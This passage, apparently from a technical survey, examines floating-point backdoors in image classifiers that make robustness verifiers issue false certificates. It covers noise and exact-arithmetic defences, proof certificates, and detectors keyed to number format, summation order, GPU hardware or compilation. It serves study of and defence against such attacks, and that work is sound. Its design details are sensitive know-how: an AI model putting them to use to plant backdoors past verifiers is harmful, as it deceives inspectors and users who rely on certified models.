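At ε = 10^-2, the clean network keeps its full accuracy, while the backdoored one drops to 37.44%. Zombori traces the loss to the constant of 1000 that the builder added to all ten of the host's scores. Only 1% to 10% of each score distinguishes one digit from another. Noise of 1% can move each raised bias by up to 10, and the weights that copy the scores can add a similar error, which is enough to put the wrong digit first. The switch is not the cause, because the test images don't contain the trigger. At ε = 10^-1, accuracy is close to the 10% expected from guessing.

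An inspector could quickly test a network without a verifier by adding 1% noise to the weights and checking whether accuracy collapses. This would catch this particular backdoor, but its sensitivity to noise comes from how the builder connected the switch to the host. Zombori notes that other structures could keep the noise apart from the scores and remove the sensitivity.

### Choosing ε

The noise has to be small enough not to change the network's behaviour and large enough that ωε is far greater than 1. In binary64, a wide range of values meets both requirements, and Zombori and colleagues choose 10^-9. Even 10^-12 would leave a remainder of about 18,000 for ω = 2^54, and according to the thesis, smaller noise should be enough in theory. The lower limit is near 10^-16, where rounding would return most weights to their original values.

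If the network's weights are stored in binary32, noise of 10^-9 has no effect. Neighbouring numbers in that format differ by at least 6 parts in 100 million, so every weight rounds back to its original value. Noise of 10^-6 would change most weights, and the clean digit classifier tolerates it.

The range is much narrower if the verifier calculates in binary32. A builder then needs an ω of only 2^24, and ε = 10^-6 leaves a remainder of about 17. Rounding can still decide the outcome when the sum falls between 0 and 1, which would happen in about 2% of draws. With ε = 10^-4, the remainder is about 1,700 and the problem almost disappears. The clean classifier's accuracy is still 98.11% at that level, but Zombori and colleagues did not measure its adversarial error there.

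### Certifying the perturbed network instead

Zombori and colleagues suggest that, as an alternative to repeated draws, an authority could approve the perturbed network in place of the one the builder submitted. A single draw is then enough to deal with the switch. If the noise has turned the backdoor off, the approved network lacks it, and if the backdoor still works, the verifier can detect it and the network fails verification.

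Approving the perturbed network is also safer when the builder expects the noise. Such a builder could install ten separate switches and let the backdoor act only when all ten are on. This takes one extra neuron per switch, which computes ReLU(1 − C) and outputs 0 when the switch is on, and one more neuron that subtracts the sum of these outputs from 1. In the unperturbed network, the trigger turns on all ten switches together, so the backdoor works. After a random perturbation, each switch has an even chance of being permanently off, so all ten survive in only one draw out of 1,024. An inspector would need about 4,700 draws for a 99% chance of finding the backdoor, and would most likely give up long before that, having seen only "robust" verdicts. If the authority approves the perturbed network instead, the builder gains almost nothing from this design, because the noise has nearly always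 disabled the backdoor permanently.

Zombori and colleagues did not test this design or any other made with the defence in mind. Zombori's thesis, four years later, discusses the defence using the 2021 measurements and adds no such test.

The inspector must draw the noise, and the builder must not be able to predict it, because a builder who knew the random numbers in advance could choose weights that cancel exactly once the noise is added. The product must also run the perturbed weights. The original and perturbed files may differ only from about the tenth significant digit on and give the same accuracy, so the authority would have to compare the files to notice a substitution. Converting the approved weights from binary64 to binary32 for the product could undo noise as small as 10^-9.

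### Attacks that need no exact cancellation

The noise protects against one trick, in which a tiny bias decides the sign of a sum whose large terms cancel. It doesn't make the verifier sound, even for the network computed in real arithmetic, because the solver still rounds and accepts small violations. It also doesn't remove an ordinary backdoor that works without rounding. Zombori makes this point and treats the noise as a precaution that takes little effort before verification and helps only if people use it.

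A builder could get around the defence with a network like Murray's, which has biases of one million. None of its neurons depends on a 1 being lost to rounding, and tiny relative noise leaves the biases close to a million, so the rounding errors should stay about as large as before.

Zombori and colleagues expect further numerical attacks. They describe both their attack and their defence as straightforward, and conclude that a reliable verifier has to model the number format and order of operations that the network uses. Jia and Rinard write that a verifier gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs or weights unless it does this or at least allows conservatively for numerical errors. Their search for false certificates doesn't need crafted weights, so an attacker who knows the perturbed weights could also run it on a perturbed network.

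## Re-checking the verdict in exact arithmetic

MIPVerify misses the plain switch because the solver loses a 1 to rounding. An obvious remedy is to repeat the calculation without rounding. Every binary64 number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, so software can convert the weights to fractions without changing them, then add and multiply those fractions exactly. This is slow, but it must expose the plain switch. It can miss the disguised switch, whose weights may cancel only after rounding.

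### Checking a claim about every input

Running the network can confirm a reported counterexample but not a "robust" verdict, because that verdict covers every admissible input. When Gurobi reports that a problem is infeasible, it returns nothing that an inspector could run through the network.

The inspector could solve the whole query again with a solver that uses rational arithmetic. This removes rounding errors, but the inspector still has to trust a large program. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) points out that exact solvers can have programming errors too.

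Alternatively, the verifier could supply a proof of its verdict, which a much smaller program checks in exact arithmetic. The verifier can still use fast floating-point arithmetic, because a mistake would make the proof invalid. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) describes this approach, which removes the need to trust the solver. The form of the proof depends on the verifier's method. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) distinguishes four types of proof, including a set of regions that together cover all admissible inputs, with a bound for each region. For verifiers based on linear programming, the basic component is a Farkas certificate.

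### A Farkas certificate

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. The first ReLU receives b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and outputs f₁. The second receives b₂ = −2f₁ and outputs f₂, which is the network's output y. The task is to prove that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5.

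Suppose the first ReLU is off, so that b₁ is at most 0. Multiplying the equation x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0 by −1 gives

−x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0.

The left side has a maximum of −1, at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and b₁ = 0. It never reaches 0, so the first ReLU is never off. The multiplier −1 is the certificate, and anyone can check it with one line of arithmetic.

In general, the equations have the form A·V = 0, where V lists all the variables and each variable has a lower and an upper bound. Farkas' lemma says that exactly one of two things is true. Either some V within the bounds solves the equations, or there is a vector w, with one multiplier per equation, such that

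wᵀ·A·V < 0 for every V within the bounds.

Once the solver has found w, the checker multiplies the equations by w, adds them up, and substitutes the upper bound for each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower bound for each with a negative one. If the total is below zero, the equations have no solution. The checker never divides. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the time needed grows linearly with the number of non-zero entries in A and with the length of the fractions.

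### A tree of cases

The toy network still has the case where the first ReLU is on, so that f₁ = b₁. The second ReLU can then be off or on. If it is off, y is 0, which contradicts the requirement that y be at least 0.25. If it is on, b₂ is at least 0. The checker multiplies the equations x₁ − x₂ − b₁ = 0, −b₂ − 2f₁ = 0 and b₁ − f₁ = 0 by −2, 1 and −2 and adds them, which gives

−2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0.

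The largest possible value of the left side is −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so this case is impossible too.

The complete proof is a tree with two splits and three leaves. The checker first confirms that the root contains the original query. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the "off" and "on" cases of a ReLU in the network. At each leaf, it confirms that the stated contradiction holds.

Verifiers also tighten bounds, often thousands of times, and the proof has to justify any tightened bound it uses. Isac and colleagues store one vector of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, so storage does not grow with the number of tightenings. Some bounds follow from the ReLU itself. For example, if its output is at most 5, so is its input. The proof records these bounds as lemmas, and the checker accepts only lemmas that follow an agreed list of rules.

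This covers the step at which MIPVerify may lose the 1. A proof that neuron C is fixed at 0 would need multipliers showing that C's input cannot be positive. In exact arithmetic that input reaches 1, so no such multipliers exist.

Proofs can become very large because the number of leaves can double with each additional split. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) says that storing a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. Isac and colleagues note that a method guaranteed to produce short proofs would show that NP equals coNP, which would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

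### Proofs from Marabou

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, a complete verifier that combines linear programming with case splits. They tested it on four properties of each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each and are designed to prevent aircraft collisions. In 113 of the 180 cases, Marabou reported that no counterexample existed.

The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, of which 77 failed the check, or about one in 19,000. For 97 of the 113 queries, every leaf passed. Isac and colleagues ran cvc5, an SMT solver that uses more reliable arithmetic, on the 77 failed leaves. It showed that each was infeasible within 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions were right even though some of its proofs were wrong. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking a proof took less time than solving the query.

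This result has two gaps. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so the proof doesn't cover the simplification. Marabou's built-in checker also calculates in floating point, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, so it can make the same error as the verifier.

The small two-class network shows how. A counterexample to a "robust" verdict for x = 0.75 must make C at least 1/3, because only then is y₁ at least y₂. Consider a leaf in which C is on, so that

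ωB − ω + 1 − C = 0,

with B at most 1 and C at least 1/3. In exact arithmetic the largest value of the left side is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, so there is no contradiction. A floating-point checker that loses the 1 gets −1/3 and accepts the false proof. Whether Marabou's checker would do so depends on the order in which it adds the terms, and nobody appears to have tried it.

In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover that supports exact arithmetic. They used Imandra to prove that the multipliers their checker accepts rule out a solution. They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU split cover every possibility and that the rules for tightening bounds are valid. They left the correctness proof for the entire checker to future work.

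On 90 queries about a network that steers a small robot, the Imandra checker took roughly 2,000 times as long as the floating-point checker, at about 106 seconds per proof compared with about 0.05 seconds. Both accepted every proof. Desmartin and colleagues believe that much of the difference comes from data structures they chose to make the checker easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

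Proof production also works with only some of Marabou's features, according to *Marabou 2.0* (2024). More recent work tries to make the proofs easier to handle. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) starts from the observation that a single leaf may have several valid proofs. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* shows that a contradiction needs at most d + 1 of the constraints, where d is the number of dimensions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* designs a verifier around such certificates but supports the design with a worked example and makes no claims about speed.

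### Exact solving with SCIP

MIPVerify hands its problems to a MILP solver, so the closest exact equivalent is a MILP solver that does not round. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) states that floating-point solvers cannot produce independently checkable certificates. SCIP is an open-source solver, and version 10.0, from November 2025, is the first to offer users an exact mode. This mode accepts problems whose numbers are all rational and applies no tolerances. It still does much of the work in floating point for speed, with exact steps that keep the result correct.

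SCIP can also write a certificate in VIPR, a format that Cheung and colleagues designed to be simple. The certificate is a list of statements, and a checker goes through them in order, using a few rules to confirm that each one follows from earlier ones. A separate program can do this, so the inspector doesn't have to trust SCIP.

Research versions of exact SCIP that predate the 2025 release give some idea of the added computing time. In *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021), writing certificates increased solving time by 101.2% on one set of problems and by 51.4% on a set of numerically difficult ones. Checking the certificates took much less time than solving the problems. Exact solvers also lack some of the techniques that make ordinary solvers fast. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (2024) added two of these techniques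 to exact SCIP, but every simplification step that an exact library could not perform had to be turned off.

These figures come from general optimisation problems, so they are a poor guide to how long SCIP would need for an image classifier. But few of the host network's ReLUs are undecided for a typical test image, so an exact solve for a single image may be practical. Nobody appears to have published a time for such a solve.

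### The plain switch

In real arithmetic, C outputs 1 whenever the trigger is present, so the counterexample exists in the real-arithmetic network and, by Farkas' lemma, no valid proof of robustness can exist. An exact solver with enough time must find a counterexample, and an exact checker must reject any purported proof of robustness. This follows from the construction, but Zombori and colleagues report no exact re-check of their networks, and no later test appears to have been published.

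A rejected proof alone is not enough to accuse the builder. In the ACAS Xu tests, all the verdicts were correct, but 16 of the 113 queries had at least one leaf that failed. To find out whether a failed leaf hides a backdoor, the inspector can solve it again in exact arithmetic, as Isac and colleagues did. In a network without the backdoor, the leaf is infeasible. If the network contains the switch, the solver returns an input that contains the trigger, and the inspector can run the network on it.

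Exact methods are slow, but an inspector can find this backdoor by re-checking just one certificate, chosen at random from the 9,562 it affects, because all of them are false. Re-checking all of them at 106 seconds each would take almost 12 days, and the digit classifier's proofs would probably take longer than the robot's. A builder could make the backdoor harder to find by designing it to affect only a few images.

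### An exact answer to the wrong problem

An exact re-check can still go wrong if it starts from constraints that the verifier has already rounded. For example, an inspector might take the final MILP that MIPVerify builds for the backdoored classifier and solve it with exact SCIP. If MIPVerify fixed C at 0 in an earlier step, C is no longer in the problem. SCIP would then correctly prove that the problem is infeasible and could write a valid certificate of infeasibility.

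The same thing happens if software merges C's two constants into one binary64 number before the exact solver receives them, because the merge loses the 1. The solver would then conclude that C's input never exceeds 0, which is true of the altered problem but false for the network. This could occur, for example, in Marabou's simplification step, which its proofs don't cover.

*A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) addresses this difficulty in pure mathematics. It warns that checking a VIPR file verifies the result only for the problem written in that file, which may differ from the intended one because of a programming error. It also generates its problems in exact arithmetic, so that no rounding occurs before solving. Someone inspecting a neural network would similarly have to write the constraints directly from the weights, keep every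 weight and bias as a separate fraction, and discard any bounds from a floating-point solver. MIPVerify's interval bounds would be safe to keep, because they are rounded outwards.

### The disguised switch

The disguised switch replaces the weights ω and −ω with two chains of smaller weights. Let P be the exact product of the weights in the chain from B to C, and Q the size of the exact product in the chain from the constant neuron. In real arithmetic, C's largest possible input is

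P − Q + 1.

The builder needs P and Q to be equal only after rounding. If P is smaller than Q by 1 or more, then in real arithmetic C's input is never positive and the switch is always off.

A chain of two neurons is enough to show this. For readability, the example uses much larger weights than a real disguise would. The weights in the first chain are 2^30 + 3 and 2^30 − 3, and both weights in the second are 2^30. Their exact products are

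P = (2^30 + 3)(2^30 − 3) = 2^60 − 9,

Q = 2^30 · 2^30 = 2^60.

Binary64 numbers just below 2^60 are 128 apart, so a computer rounds P up to 2^60. The deployed network therefore calculates 2^60 − 2^60 + 1 = 1 when it adds the bias last, so the hidden class exists. In real arithmetic the sum is −9 + 1 = −8, so C always outputs 0 and every input is in the visible class.

Swapping the two chains reverses the difference, so C's exact input becomes 9 + 1 = 10 and the hidden class exists in real arithmetic too. The table compares both versions with the plain switch for x ≤ 0.5.

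| | Plain | Disguised, P = Q − 9 | Disguised, P = Q + 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to C in the deployed network, bias last | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input to C in the verifier, 1 lost | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact input to C | 1 | −8 | 10 |
| Hidden class in the deployed network | yes | yes | yes |
| Hidden class in real arithmetic | yes | no | yes |
| Result of an exact re-check | not robust | robust | not robust |

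In the middle column, the exact re-check confirms a certificate that is false for the deployed network. The re-check is correct for the real-arithmetic network, which is robust. MIPVerify's verdict is also correct for that network, although MIPVerify reaches it by rounding away the 1.

This example is derived from the published design, and no source appears to have tested it. But the 2021 experiments suggest that such cases are common, since Zombori and colleagues usually got matching products on the first draw. They do not say which arithmetic they used for the comparison, but they must have compared rounded products, because the exact products of 20 or 50 random weights would almost never be equal.

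At ω = 2^54, rounding after each layer changes the product by up to about 2. If these errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a rough estimate is that the two exact products typically differ by about 5 after 20 layers, with either sign equally likely. The switch would then be permanently off in real arithmetic for a little over 40% of the networks, and for nearly half at larger values of ω.

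A builder who expects an exact re-check can use a short program to calculate P and Q exactly, and draw new weights until P is smaller than Q by at least 1. By the estimate, this should take two or three matching draws. Szász and colleagues later designed networks to be harmless in real arithmetic from the start.

Zombori and colleagues argued in 2021 that "striving for precision is a wrong direction", because deployed networks also round. The exact certifier that Murray tested has the same limitation. Adding random noise to the weights does expose this version of the switch. At ω = 2^60, noise of relative size 10^-9 changes the difference between P and Q by around a billion, far more than the original difference of 9. In about half of all draws, the hidden class then also exists in real arithmetic, so an exact re-check of the perturbed network would find it.

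## Backdoors that exist only in the deployed network

Szász and colleagues built five backdoored digit classifiers whose trigger is the number format or the summation order of the computer that runs them. Three are designed to be harmless in real arithmetic, so a verifier that is sound and complete for the real-arithmetic network must certify them wherever it would certify the host network. Szász and colleagues stress that verifying in full precision solves this problem only if the deployed network also runs in full precision.

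### A neuron with constant inputs

In the 2021 switch, the input image determines whether the large terms in neuron C cancel. The 2025 networks replace C with a neuron that does not depend on the image at all, called a detector. Its inputs are all 1, so it outputs the sum of its weights and its bias:

D = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + b

In exact arithmetic, D is one fixed number. A computer may get a different number, depending on its number format and the order in which it adds the terms. The default order is left to right with the bias last, which is common in programs that run on a single CPU thread.

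The host is the MNIST classifier from the 2021 attack. D determines whether the plain or the shifted copy of the classifier's scores is used, much as C did. The builder can make the shift happen either when D is 0 or when D is at least 0.5. Extra filters again supply the constant inputs. A detector for the number format needs one filter, and the detectors for the summation order need 3 or 15.

When the backdoor is active, it affects every image, altered or not. If an image of a 7 is certified, every image within the radius should get the label 7, so the unaltered image is already a counterexample if the deployed network labels it an 8. The wrong label may still be stable. On a computer that always adds in the same order, small alterations don't change the label from 8, so the certificate is wrong only about which label the images get.

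### Detecting the number format

The precision detector computes ω + 1 − ω with ω = 2^24, so D is 0 in binary32 but 1 in binary64 and in exact arithmetic.

Szász and colleagues built two networks from this detector. The first shifts the labels when D is 0, so it misbehaves in binary32 and works normally in binary64. The second shifts them when D is 1, so it misbehaves in binary64 and works normally in binary32. Real arithmetic gives the same D as binary64, so the first network is harmless in real arithmetic, and an exact re-check would confirm its false certificates. The second also misbehaves in real arithmetic, so an exact re-check catches it.

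A second detector with ω = 2^53 could close that gap. It outputs 0 in both binary32 and binary64, and 1 in exact arithmetic. If the labels shift only when the 2^24 detector outputs 1 and the 2^53 detector outputs 0, the network misbehaves in binary64 but not in binary32 or exact arithmetic. This follows from the arithmetic alone, and no source appears to describe an implementation.

### Detecting the summation order

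The three detectors for the summation order, Order1, Order2 and Order3, are progressively harder for verifiers.

Order1 adds 15 identical blocks. Each block contains ω/4 four times, then 1 once, then −ω/4 four times, which makes 135 terms in all. In the default order, the first four terms of a block add up to ω, the 1 is lost to rounding, and the last four terms bring the total back to 0. Every block therefore sums to 0, so D is 0 and the network works normally. Many other orders preserve some of the 1s and give a result from 1 to 15, which triggers the shift. In exact arithmetic, none of the 1s are lost and D is 15.

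In its default order, Order2 sums 512 copies of 1/256 to get 2, then adds ω and finally the bias −ω. Both formats can represent ω + 2 exactly, so D is 2 and the network works normally. But if ω comes early, each 1/256 added after it is too small to change the total. When a program adds the terms one at a time with the bias last, D is 0 if at most 256 small terms come before ω, because their sum is at most 1 and rounding removes it. About half of the possible positions for ω therefore trigger the shift.

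Order3 has the same structure, with 512 copies of 1 in place of 1/256. D is 512 in the default order. It is 0 only if ω comes first or second, because adding two 1s before ω is enough to make D nonzero. When the bias is added last, only 2 of the 513 possible positions for ω trigger the shift.

| Network | Exact D | D when deployed | D that triggers the shift | Exact re-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
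| Precision, misbehaves in binary32 | 1 | 0 in binary32, 1 in binary64 | 0 | misses it |
| Precision, misbehaves in binary64 | 1 | 0 in binary32, 1 in binary64 | 1 | catches it |
| Order1 | 15 | 0 by default, 1 to 15 in many other orders | any value except 0 | catches it |
| Order2 | 2 | 2 by default, 0 if ω comes early | 0 | misses it |
| Order3 | 512 | 512 by default, 0 if ω comes first or second | 0 | misses it |

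The last column comes from comparing the exact value with the value that triggers the shift. The re-check catches two of the networks, but the query must be for the correct label. These networks label a 7 as an 8 in real arithmetic, so a query for the label 8 could still return "robust". A faster exact solver or a better proof checker would not catch the other three, because their certificates are true of the real-arithmetic network.

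### Where the backdoors became active

Szász and colleagues ran the networks on one computer with an AMD processor and an Nvidia graphics card (GPU). The precision detectors worked as designed. Accuracy on the MNIST test set was 98.11% in the harmless format and 0.11% in the format that activates the backdoor. The remaining 0.11% consists of images that the host network misclassifies and the shift happens to correct.

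The tests of the order detectors used two software libraries, PyTorch and Flux, on both CPU and GPU, and varied the batch size, which is the number of images processed together. The table shows which backdoors were active in each of the eight environments. Accuracy was 0.11% wherever a backdoor was active and 98.11% elsewhere.

| Library and hardware | Batch size | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
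| PyTorch, CPU | 1 | active | inactive | inactive |
| PyTorch, GPU | 1 | active | inactive | inactive |
| Flux, CPU | 1 | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Flux, GPU | 1 | active | active | inactive |
| PyTorch, CPU | 10 | active | inactive | inactive |
| PyTorch, GPU | 10 | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Flux, CPU | 10 | active | inactive | inactive |
| Flux, GPU | 10 | inactive | inactive | inactive |

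Batch size alone can switch a backdoor on or off. With PyTorch on the GPU, Order1 was active for single images and inactive for batches of ten. With Flux on the CPU, it was active only for the batches. A service that groups images when it is busy could therefore behave differently under heavy load. The builder needs to know the target environment in detail, because changing the library or batch size can disable the attack.

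Order3 was never active in any of the eight environments. A likely reason is that parallel software adds up groups of terms separately, so most of the 1s are added to each other before they are added to ω. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should reject Order3 anyway, because it is very hard to work out every order a complex environment might use. Their argument is sound for a certificate meant to cover every order. But for these eight environments, a "robust" verdict on Order3 would be correct wherever the host is robust, so the experiment shows a gap in the verifiers' guarantee but not a working attack.

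### Easy to notice, unless the builder adds an input trigger

Anyone who runs the test set in the target environment will notice a classifier that gets nearly every image wrong. PyTorch uses binary32 by default, so an ordinary accuracy test in PyTorch would expose the network that misbehaves in binary32. The same test on the CPU would expose Order1. Order2 is better hidden because only one of the eight environments activates it.

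Szász and colleagues say that their aim was theoretical and that they largely ignored the practical side of an attack. They suggest making the backdoor depend on both the environment and the image. For example, the labels could shift only if the network runs in binary32 and the top-left pixel is brighter than a chosen value.

They did not test this combination, but its effect follows from the two designs. In real arithmetic, the precision detector keeps the backdoor inactive whatever value the pixel has, so the network has the host's adversarial error of 4.38%. An exact re-check would confirm that figure and miss the backdoor. An accuracy test on the target machine would also miss it, because no test image contains the trigger and accuracy in binary32 would still be 98.11%. Yet with the 2021 threshold of 0.05, every test image would have a counterexample in binary32 within the radius of 0.1.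 An attack search could find the single-pixel version if it ran the network in binary32.

### What the verifiers reported

Szász and colleagues used the same verifiers and 100 images as in their retest of the 2021 attack. They tested the verifiers that calculate in binary64 on the precision network that misbehaves in binary32. β-CROWN can also run in binary32, and they tested that version on the network that misbehaves in binary64. "Caught" again means that the verifier certified none of the images.

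| Verifiers | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

Every verifier missed the precision attack it was given. The complete verifiers certified 97 images, DeepPoly 96 and DeepZ 94, the same numbers as for the clean host.

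For the verifiers that ran in binary64, these verdicts are correct in real arithmetic, because the network they received is harmless in real arithmetic. But the network given to the binary32 version of β-CROWN misbehaves in both real arithmetic and binary64, so its 97 certificates are false for both. β-CROWN can therefore be unsound even for the real-arithmetic network, although it detected the 2021 switch when running in binary64.

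All the verifiers caught Order1, as any verifier that is sound for the real-arithmetic network must. MIPVerify and MN-BaB caught it partly because their own software added the terms in an order that activated the backdoor, so the network misclassified even the clean images. That order was a matter of luck, because a verifier on another machine could use one that leaves the backdoor inactive.

Order2 separates the verifiers that widen their intervals to allow for rounding from those that do not. In binary64, DeepPoly and DeepZ add an error term of 2^-52 times a number's size, which is 2 for ω = 2^53. Over the two additions that involve ω, the allowance grows to about 6 in each direction. The exact value of D in Order2 is 2, so the widened interval includes 0 and the verifier has to consider the shifted labels. In Order3, D is 512, so an allowance of 6 is far too small for the interval to include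 0. Szász and colleagues also mention the wider intervals and the order in which the verifiers add as possible reasons for the success on Order2, and they describe the successes as lucky accidents.

No verdict on Order2 can be right for both the real-arithmetic network and every deployed one. The real-arithmetic network is as robust as the host, while the network on Flux with a GPU mislabels nearly every image. RefinePoly is meant to be complete, so if its target were the real-arithmetic network, it should have certified about 97 of the 100 images. It certified none, which protects Flux users but is wrong by the standard it is meant to meet.

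### Inspecting and perturbing the detectors

The designers consider the large weights obvious. Searching for large path products and constant neurons reveals the 2021 switch and should also reveal the detectors.

Order3 does require a change to one other check, which compares a neuron's possible rounding error with its highest value. A single addition near ω loses at most 1, which is small next to a total of 512, but losing 1 hundreds of times in a row produces a large error. The inspector therefore has to add up the possible errors of all the neuron's additions before making the comparison.

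Random noise on the weights is less effective here than against the 2021 switch. Zombori and colleagues recommend relative noise of 10^-9, which works because their ω is at least 2^54. For the precision detector, the noise changes a term of size ω by at most

2^24 × 10^-9 ≈ 0.017.

Noise of 10^-9 affects D through the weight ω, the constant input it multiplies, and the bias −ω. Together these can move D by about 0.05, so in binary64 it stays between 0.95 and 1.05. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the perturbed network still works normally and the verifier still certifies it. Converting the weights to binary32 removes the noise, so D is 0 again and the backdoor works as before.

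Noise of 10^-6 is a thousand times larger and can move D by up to about 50. In nearly half of all draws, this makes D negative, and the ReLU turns it into 0. The labels then shift in binary64 as well as in binary32, so a verifier can find the fault. In most other draws, D is well above 0 in both formats and the backdoor is permanently off. In the 2021 measurements, this much noise did not change the clean digit classifier's adversarial error.

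The amount of noise needed to disrupt the order detectors depends on the floating-point format. With ω = 2^53, even noise of 10^-9 moves the sum by millions, which overwhelms both the 2 in Order2 and the 512 in Order3. With ω = 2^24, noise of 10^-6 can overwhelm the 2 but not the 512. An inspector would need noise of about 10^-4 for Order3, and the clean classifier kept its full accuracy at that level. These figures are calculated from the construction, and no published experiment appears to have tested noise on any of the five networks.

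### Large biases without a chosen trigger

Even without a detector, a builder can make the deployed network differ from the real-arithmetic one by adding large biases that cancel, as Murray did. In binary32, numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so a neuron that should output 1,000,000.7 outputs 1,000,000.6875. The output layer multiplies these values by its weights and adds them up, which creates further rounding errors of similar relative size. All these errors remain in the scores after the biases cancel.

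The exact-arithmetic certifier that Murray tested does not detect the alteration. Its Lipschitz constant depends on the weights but not the biases, so the alteration does not change it, and the top score's lead barely changes.

Murray altered a network for Fashion MNIST (a set of clothing images) and one for CIFAR-10 in the same way as the MNIST network. For each certified test image, he searched within the standard radius for an image that the binary32 network labels differently. The radii here limit the Euclidean distance between the two images, not the change to each pixel.

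| Dataset | Added bias | Radius | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 0.3 | 24 of 9,549 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

All three counts are lower bounds. Both images in each pair use ordinary 8-bit pixel values, so they could come from normal image files. The same search found nothing on the unaltered networks, which suggests that the added biases are the cause. The Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, so an inspector who checked only accuracy would have little reason to be suspicious.

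These certificates come from an incomplete certifier, but a complete verifier that answers correctly for the real-arithmetic network would also have to certify any image that is robust in real arithmetic. Murray's test started from the binary32 network's scores for each unaltered image, so rounding in those scores may have helped some images to pass. For the other images, an exact re-check would confirm the certificate, as it does for the network that misbehaves in binary32.

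Networks with large biases are less useful to an attacker than a detector is. The builder makes the rounding errors larger but does not choose which images they affect or which label results. A detector shifts every label whenever the environment matches. With large biases, the attacker has to search for a counterexample near each image and usually finds none.

### Backdoors tied to hardware

Later work uses the small numerical differences that already exist between ordinary machines. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 100 × 100 table whose entries are all 0.01. The sum of their squares should be exactly 1, but an Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905, because the two GPUs group the additions differently.

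Their backdoor makes a network give one label for a chosen image on one GPU and a different label on another. They train the network so that the image lies very close to a decision boundary, where small differences between the GPUs' calculations can decide the label. They tested three image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using four GPU models and a virtualised version of the A100. For each pair of devices, they tried 100 randomly chosen images.

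In binary32, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of devices except the A100 and its virtualised version running ResNet-18. Those two produced bit-identical results, so the attack had no difference to exploit. The backdoored networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. In a harder test, where only one device was supposed to give the wrong label and all the others the right one, the attack succeeded between 64% and 99% of the time. The attack also worked more than half the time with up to four chosen images in the same network, but not with five.

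Some changes to how the network runs weaken the backdoor without reliably removing it. Mixed-precision inference, which does part of the calculation in a shorter number format, reduced the success rate to between about 10% and 25%. Changing the batch size stopped some backdoors and left others almost untouched. Further training on clean data was much more effective. After a single step, the backdoor survived in at most about 6% of cases.

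Möller and colleagues report no test against a robustness verifier. Their construction suggests that a verifier would do better than the detectors did. The chosen image lies so close to a decision boundary that the real-arithmetic network should have a counterexample near it at any usual radius. A complete verifier that could handle the network should therefore not certify that image, and an exact re-check should give the same result. But the inspector does not know which image the builder chose. A "not robust" result also would not show that someone had planted a backdoor, because ordinary networks have many images near a decision boundary.

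### Backdoors that appear after compilation

A deep learning compiler translates a network into a faster program for a particular machine. It often merges neighbouring operations, which changes how the program rounds. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) first measured this effect on three ordinary networks with three unmodified compilers. The outputs changed in every case, by between about 10^-12 and 10^-6, but the labels of the 100 sampled inputs stayed the same.

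They then built networks in which this difference activates a backdoor. The backdoor works only if the network has been compiled and the image contains a particular patch, similar to the combination of environment and input that Szász and colleagues suggested. Across six image classifiers, three compilers and two kinds of hardware, the patch had no more effect than chance before compilation. After compilation, it produced the attacker's chosen label in 96.6% to 100% of cases. On clean images, the original and compiled networks agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so comparing them on normal test data would show almost no difference.

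Four published backdoor detectors, which look for signs of a hidden trigger, rated the uncompiled networks about as normal as clean ones. The attack can also target one combination of compiler and device. A version aimed at one compiler on a GPU succeeded 99.79% of the time in that setting and only at chance level in the five other settings tested. Additional training reduced the attack's success rate on three networks to between about 5% and 24%, still above chance for each.

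Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, without altering them. For 31 of these, they found a pattern that made the compiled model give a different label from the original at least 80% of the time, even when they replaced the rest of the image with random values. The patterns were fairly large, and they chose to start the search from images on which the top two scores were almost equal. Compilation can therefore change the labels that unmodified models give, but the experiment did not measure how often this happens with normal images.

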